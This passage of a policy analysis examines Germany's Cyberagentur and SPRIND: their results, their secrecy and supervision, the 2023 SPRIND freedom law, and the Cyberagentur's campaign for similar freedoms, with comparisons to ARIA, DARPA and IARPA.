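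ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools that AI systems could use to prove software correct. It later cancelled a second funding round for uses outside cybersecurity. In its *Safeguarded AI* updates, ARIA said that events had disproved the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Few public funders state in writing that an assumption has failed. ARIA's decision was easier than the one the Cyberagentur faces in its competitions, because ARIA had not yet awarded the £18 million and it let existing projects run to their planned end.

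DARPA and IARPA are more open about technical shortcomings than about cancellations. DARPA eliminated 35 of 42 teams in public. After the semifinal, it also corrected a mistake in its rules that had disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. IARPA's final report on TrojAI lists what remains unsolved and acknowledges that the programme involved fewer outside researchers than IARPA had hoped. Neither agency stopped its programme early, so these cases are better evidence of honesty about results than of willingness to cancel programmes.

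The Cyberagentur does drop teams. The federal government counts 26 abandoned projects, which is high compared with the 14 programmes running in early 2026. The count is a poor measure of how much risk the agency takes, because a competition with one winner must produce losers even if all the research succeeds. HSK's four losing teams and RSML's two account for at most six of the 26. The agency named MANTRA, a project led by the company asvin, as the losing team in the last HSK round. It said the two winners had convinced the jury with their scientific ambition and their possible usefulness to the security services. It praised MANTRA's results but did not say where the project had fallen short.

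The Cyberagentur is more candid about the risk of failure beforehand. Its *Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in a Security Context (HEGEMON)* warns that the teams may find no suitable way to evaluate some AI systems, since any benchmark covers only specific tasks. A full account of such a failure would be useful to every authority that wants to buy such a model. SPRIND also plans for failure when it pays inventors to try to break their own technology, but how much others benefit depends on whether it publishes what went wrong.

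### What the Cyberagentur can point to so far

When Science|Business pressed Hummert for tangible results, he named the headband from Zander Labs, the product of the €30 million brain-computer programme. It reads electrical signals through the scalp. Most earlier devices require users to imagine particular movements or commands, but this one is supposed to detect tiredness or loss of concentration while people work, without training or long calibration. A computer could then adapt, for instance when an air traffic controller becomes drowsy after lunch.

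The headband has reached hospital trials, which is further than most early-stage research gets in a few years. But a hospital trial does not show that the police or the armed forces, the users the agency has to serve, will want it.

The Cyberagentur's mobile quantum computer programme aims to build a quantum computer small and robust enough for use in the field. Most of today's quantum computers need specialised laboratories. In 2024 the agency hired three teams for more than €35 million. Two are building machines that store information in electrically trapped ions, and the third uses tiny defects in synthetic diamonds, which need less cooling. By August 2026 the total had risen to more than €44 million, according to the agency's *Quantum computing is becoming mobile and field-ready*.

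That month neQxt, one of the two teams working with ions, demonstrated a first working version to agency staff. The company said it had met its milestone and in some respects exceeded it. The agency has not yet compared the three machines, and a fair comparison will be hard because size, weight and power consumption matter as much as computing performance. The final choice among them will test the programme better than one team's milestone does. The Next Web's *Germany picks 4 startups to deliver world's first quantum computer* (2024) reported that the current phase would run until 2027, after which only one candidate would remain.

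It is too early to judge whether the Cyberagentur's research is useful. Science|Business reported that a project usually lasts five years and that it normally takes another five to get to something that works in practice. RSML began in 2023, so on that schedule the security services might be using its results in about 2033. Prototypes can already be judged on whether they pass demanding tests, though, and HEGEMON's leaderboard should soon provide some of the first public scores.

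Secrecy will make the Cyberagentur harder to evaluate later. The agency counts transparency among its principles and publishes annual research reports, but it does not disclose its most sensitive projects. Teams that Science|Business contacted would not describe their experience of working with it. An intelligence service may already be using a result that the public will never hear about, and an expensive failure could stay hidden too. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the users are security services. But IARPA also works for intelligence agencies, and it was still able to publish TrojAI's test methods and unsolved problems. The Cyberagentur could do the same for RSML without revealing where the authorities use the technology.

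## The SPRIND freedom law and the Cyberagentur's case for the same freedoms

Until the end of 2023, SPRIND financed start-ups mainly by founding limited companies that it owned outright and asking the responsible ministries for loans, which the companies had to repay. An inventor who wanted substantial funding from SPRIND therefore had to work for a state-owned company.

The government had originally promised SPRIND more freedom. SPRIND's director, Rafael Laguna de la Vera (2023), recalled in *Sachverständigenanhörung im Ausschuss für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* that the cabinet decided in August 2018 that the agency should be able to carry its whole budget over from year to year and set salaries without outside approval. Two months later the Federal Audit Office, which examines government spending, sent parliament a critical report on the planned agency. The office recommended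 repayable funding for research close to application and opposed a special fund outside the ordinary budget. The ministries followed this advice when they designed the loans.

Even so, by November 2023 SPRIND's 50 or so staff had reviewed more than 1,300 proposals and founded 13 subsidiaries, each of which was to receive €20 million to €80 million over five years. Laguna de la Vera put that year's spending on projects at about €170 million and the cost of selecting and looking after them at about €7 million. He complained about slow procedures and uncertain planning. For example, the government froze 20 per cent of the agency's budget every year.

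### What the law gives SPRIND

The SPRIND freedom law took effect at the end of December 2023. The Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes the three-page text as *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023).

**Funding instruments (section 1).** SPRIND may award grants in its own name, as a public authority does. It may also buy and sell shares in companies, commission research and make loans, including ones that later convert into shares.

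Under section 4 of the SPRIND freedom law, SPRIND can found subsidiaries for its projects without the usual approval procedure and buy up to 25 per cent of another company without federal consent. A larger stake needs the finance ministry's agreement. The ministry has four weeks from receiving a complete application to object, and silence counts as consent. If it objects, it has to decide within three months of receiving the application, and silence again counts as consent. The government's bill had instead given the ministry three months for stakes worth less than €10 million and set no deadline for more expensive ones.

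**Supervision (section 2).** German law distinguishes legal supervision, in which a ministry checks only whether an agency obeys the law, from subject-matter supervision, in which the ministry can also question whether a decision is sensible. SPRIND is subject to both, but under the law the research ministry is to concentrate on whether SPRIND has proper procedures and uses its money economically. This should keep officials from reopening the choice of individual projects. The ministry can demand any information it wants.

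Laguna de la Vera had asked parliament to drop subject-matter supervision, arguing that SPRIND's supervisory board already did the same job more thoroughly. In their *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU* (2023), the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, also called for legal supervision only. Parliament kept subject-matter supervision, but section 7 of the law required the government to evaluate by the end of January 2026 how well it worked, and then consider changing the law.

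Section 3 of the SPRIND freedom law allows the federal budget to let SPRIND manage up to 30 per cent of its funding for innovations itself, so that this part does not lapse at the end of the year. This is well short of the full carry-over the cabinet promised in 2018. Under the same section, half of what SPRIND earns from selling shares or intellectual property is supposed to go back into its funding. Laguna de la Vera wanted SPRIND to keep all of it, because he feared that the government would come to expect its part of the income and that SPRIND might then sell at the wrong time for the project.

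**Pay (section 5).** The ban on better pay forbids bodies funded by the federal government from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND can make exceptions for compelling reasons, both for its own staff and for companies in which it holds shares. Private companies that receive its grants or loans can also be exempted during their first five years of funding. The bill had limited this exemption to two years, and Laguna de la Vera warned that companies might then have to rewrite employment contracts.

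### Who controls the money

The Social Democrats, who were part of the government, said in the SPD-Fraktion's *Mehr Spielräume für die Agentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023) that they would insist on proper transparency in return for SPRIND's greater freedom. The small-business association BVMW was more critical. In its lobby-register entry on the bill, *Gesetz zur Befreiung der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen (SPRIND)* (2025), it objected that an agency with such a large budget would face neither adequate controls nor a duty to explain its decisions. It wanted published selection criteria, regular checks on spending and a clear line between breakthroughs and ordinary innovations.

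The final text of the law deals with control better than with transparency. Section 6 gives the Federal Audit Office the right to examine SPRIND, and section 7 required an evaluation of its funding by the end of 2024. Section 1 defines a breakthrough innovation so broadly that solving an important technological, social or ecological problem is enough. The law does not require SPRIND to publish its selection criteria or the reasons for a decision. The Christian Democrats had proposed performance indicators and regular reports to parliament on whether SPRIND met them, but the law contains neither.

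Britain gave ARIA more freedom than Germany gave SPRIND. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 keeps ministers out of most of ARIA's decisions and exempts it from public procurement rules and the Freedom of Information Act, although the National Audit Office audits its accounts. The SPRIND law has neither exemption and mainly gives SPRIND more financial flexibility. ARIA's Freedom of Information exemption, which shields it from journalists, is more questionable than its independence from ministers.

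### What the Cyberagentur has

The 2023 law applies only to SPRIND. The Cyberagentur has to work with the ordinary rules for a federally owned company.

| Subject | SPRIND | Cyberagentur |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of funding | Grants, loans, shares and research contracts | Research contracts and prizes |
| Buying shares | Up to 25 per cent without federal consent | No special right |
| Carrying money over | Up to 30 per cent of funding for innovations | No right of its own in law |
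| Higher pay | Exceptions for compelling reasons | No exception of its own in law |
| Supervision | Research ministry, with a focus on procedures and economy | Interior and defence ministries, with no such focus laid down in law |
| Procurement | Pre-commercial procurement | Pre-commercial procurement |

The Cyberagentur is freer than it may appear from the table. As a limited company it already has some independence, and it needed only a new strategy, not a law, to extend its work to TRL 5 and 6. It is at a disadvantage mainly in pay and multi-year budgeting, and because no law limits how closely two ministries may supervise it.

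### The campaign for a law

The 2025 coalition agreement promised an Innovation Freedom Act to cut bureaucracy in research. That July the Cyberagentur, a company owned by two ministries, began lobbying on the act by entering its requests in parliament's lobbying register. In the entry, *Innovationsstärkung Cybersicherheitsforschung* (2025), the agency asks for better conditions for cybersecurity research and for help in combining civilian and military work. The entry does not mention a separate law for the agency.

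Four months later, on 6 November 2025, Hummert was a guest at the first meeting of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's strategy group for technology and innovation. When Merz invited him to comment at the end, Hummert proposed a law for the Cyberagentur modelled on SPRIND's, according to the Cyberagentur (2025). He does support some rules, and a day earlier had urged parliament's research committee to make security requirements binding for publicly funded research projects.

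Merz might have been expected to sympathise, since he was the first signatory of the Christian Democrats' 2023 motion. But the motion also argued that the work of SPRIND and the Cyberagentur should be brought together in some suitable way. If he still held that view as chancellor, he might prefer closer cooperation, or even a merger, to a second freedom law.

In February 2026 the Cyberagentur gained an influential supporter when EFI advised the government to give it more room to act quickly. In *EFI report recommends*, the agency welcomed this as an impetus for its own freedom act, which it said would speed up decisions, contracts and funding. The agency read a lot into a single sentence, since EFI did not say whether it needed a law, a change in the budget or merely less interference from its owners.

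In its three campaign statements, the Cyberagentur also doesn't name any rule it wants abolished or any project that a rule delayed. SPRIND's director, by contrast, went through the bill section by section in 2023, and parliament changed several of the points he criticised. EFI wrote that year that SPRIND's freedoms could be extended to other institutions if they proved successful. The two evaluations that the SPRIND law requires would therefore be obvious evidence for the Cyberagentur's case, but it has not mentioned them in its appeals.

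### Two reforms that have not helped

By early December 2026 the Cyberagentur had no freedom law, and the Innovation Freedom Act, which it had hoped to influence, was still unfinished. When Green members of parliament asked about the act in late 2025, the Bundesregierung (2025) answered that it was still examining what the act should contain and could not estimate how much work the act would save. The cabinet had said in November that most of its planned measures against bureaucracy, including this one, would be adopted by mid-2026.

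By July 2026 the government had moved the target for most of these measures to the end of the year. In its second report on cutting bureaucracy, the Bundesregierung (2026) listed the act among measures still in preparation, now as part of a wider "innovation freedom offensive" that also includes simpler administrative procedures. The short description concerns research funding in general and does not mention the Cyberagentur. The research network Berliner Forschungsnetzwerk expected the act to deal with quite different subjects, and its *Schaffung eines Innovationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2026) lists gene therapy, animal experiments, research data and spin-off companies. At the end of August the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German organisation for applied research, was still calling for swift action, together with the country's main industry federation, in its *Freedom to Innovate as a Driver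 of Industrial Growth* (2026).

One part of the offensive did become law. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz, or Academic Freedom Act, already let certain research organisations, including Fraunhofer, use money raised from third parties to pay staff above the public scale. In March 2026 the federal government's draft law, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026), proposed extending this to other non-profit institutes. The Bundestag passed an amended version on 24 September, and *Gräßle/Müller* (2026), a Christian Democrat press release, presented the vote as a sign that the offensive was speeding up. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved the law in October. Baden-Württemberg's research minister expected 150 institutions to benefit, according to dpa-AFX's *Forschungseinrichtungen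 dürfen Top-Forscher besser bezahlen* (2026).

The Cyberagentur is not one of them. The amendment is for non-profit research institutes that receive public money for individual projects but no regular federal funding for the institution as a whole. The Bundesrat suggested a different definition of who should qualify, but the Bundesregierung (2026) rejected it because it would have removed this restriction. The Cyberagentur funds research but does none itself. The exception would be of little use to it anyway, because institutes may pay the higher salaries only from non-public money, and the Cyberagentur is funded from the federal budget.

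### Would SPRIND's freedoms suit the Cyberagentur?

Parliament wrote the SPRIND law for an agency that builds up companies. The Cyberagentur buys research, so copying the whole law would give it several powers it hardly needs.

Shareholdings are the clearest case. If the agency owned a fifth of a team in one of its competitions, its jury would be deciding whether the agency's own investment survived. It could keep investment and judging apart, but only with more staff and more rules. A stake of a quarter or less would also offer limited protection against foreign takeovers such as IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, because it does not normally allow an investor to stop the other owners from selling. The agency's existing veto over the use of results abroad protects it more directly.

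Grants would not suit the agency much better. Grant recipients usually keep the results, so the agency would lose that veto. Grants could still be useful for university research that is far from any application.

Being able to carry unspent money into the next budget year, by contrast, would help the Cyberagentur. Its competitions run for years and can be delayed, as RSML was between planning and research, and delays push payments into a later budget year. The government can already authorise contracts that run for several years, but an agency that can keep unspent money does not have to ask for it again.

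The case for higher pay is plausible but weaker than it looks. Specialists in cryptography or AI security can earn more in industry, and DARPA has had special hiring rules since the 1990s. But the Cyberagentur has grown fast despite the federal pay scale. To justify higher pay, it would have to show that it loses the particular people it needs most.

The deadline for the finance ministry may be the most useful idea to copy, but for approving programmes rather than buying shares. If the agency's two owners have to approve a programme, treating silence as consent after four weeks would stop one ministry from holding up the other. This would cost nothing, and either ministry could still object.

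None of this would provide a buyer for what a competition produces, and neither would the mandate for follow-on projects that EFI recommends. In January 2026 the Bundestag passed a law on faster procurement for the Bundeswehr that encourages "innovation partnerships", in which a single contract covers both development and purchase and the buyer can withdraw after each stage. EFI points out that such partnerships were already possible in principle before the law. To use one for a Cyberagentur project, the Bundeswehr would have to commit itself as the buyer at the start, which is difficult when the technology is ten years away but realistic for work at TRL 5 or 6.

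New rules described in the government's July report also let federal bodies give start-ups contracts of up to €100,000 directly, and ease purchasing further for security authorities. If the rules apply to the Cyberagentur, they could speed up its preliminary studies, though not its big competitions.

### Why security customers call for closer control

SPRIND's companies eventually have to find customers and private investors, and the public can judge SPRIND's decisions by whether they do. The Cyberagentur works for security services, and some of its projects are secret, as are the government's own figures on its budget. Ministries, auditors and parliament therefore have to do much of the checking that customers and journalists do for SPRIND. Limiting supervision to questions of legality, as the Christian Democrats once proposed for SPRIND, would remove a larger share of the oversight of the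 Cyberagentur than of SPRIND.

The kind of research the agency funds also matters. Research on protecting a power grid can also show how to attack one, and tools for analysing large amounts of data can be used for surveillance. A project may be legal as research and still produce something the police should not have. Legal supervision would not catch this, but a ministry that can question a programme's purpose might. The ministries are not ideal guardians, however, because some of them oversee the services that want the tools. In 2003, the US Congress cut off DARPA's money for Total Information Awareness after objections from outside the department that was paying for it.

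Supporters of a freedom law can fairly answer that close supervision has drawbacks too. Officials with urgent problems tend to want quick results, and an agency that has to satisfy two ministries may avoid the odd ideas it was founded to try. But most of the freedoms that would help the Cyberagentur concern budgets, salaries and deadlines, and parliament could grant them without giving up any say over what the agency researches. In return, it could ask for a regular report on every programme, including the secret ones, which it did not ask of SPRIND. A small Bundestag committee already examines the intelligence services' budgets behind closed doors, and it could read such a report without making the projects public.
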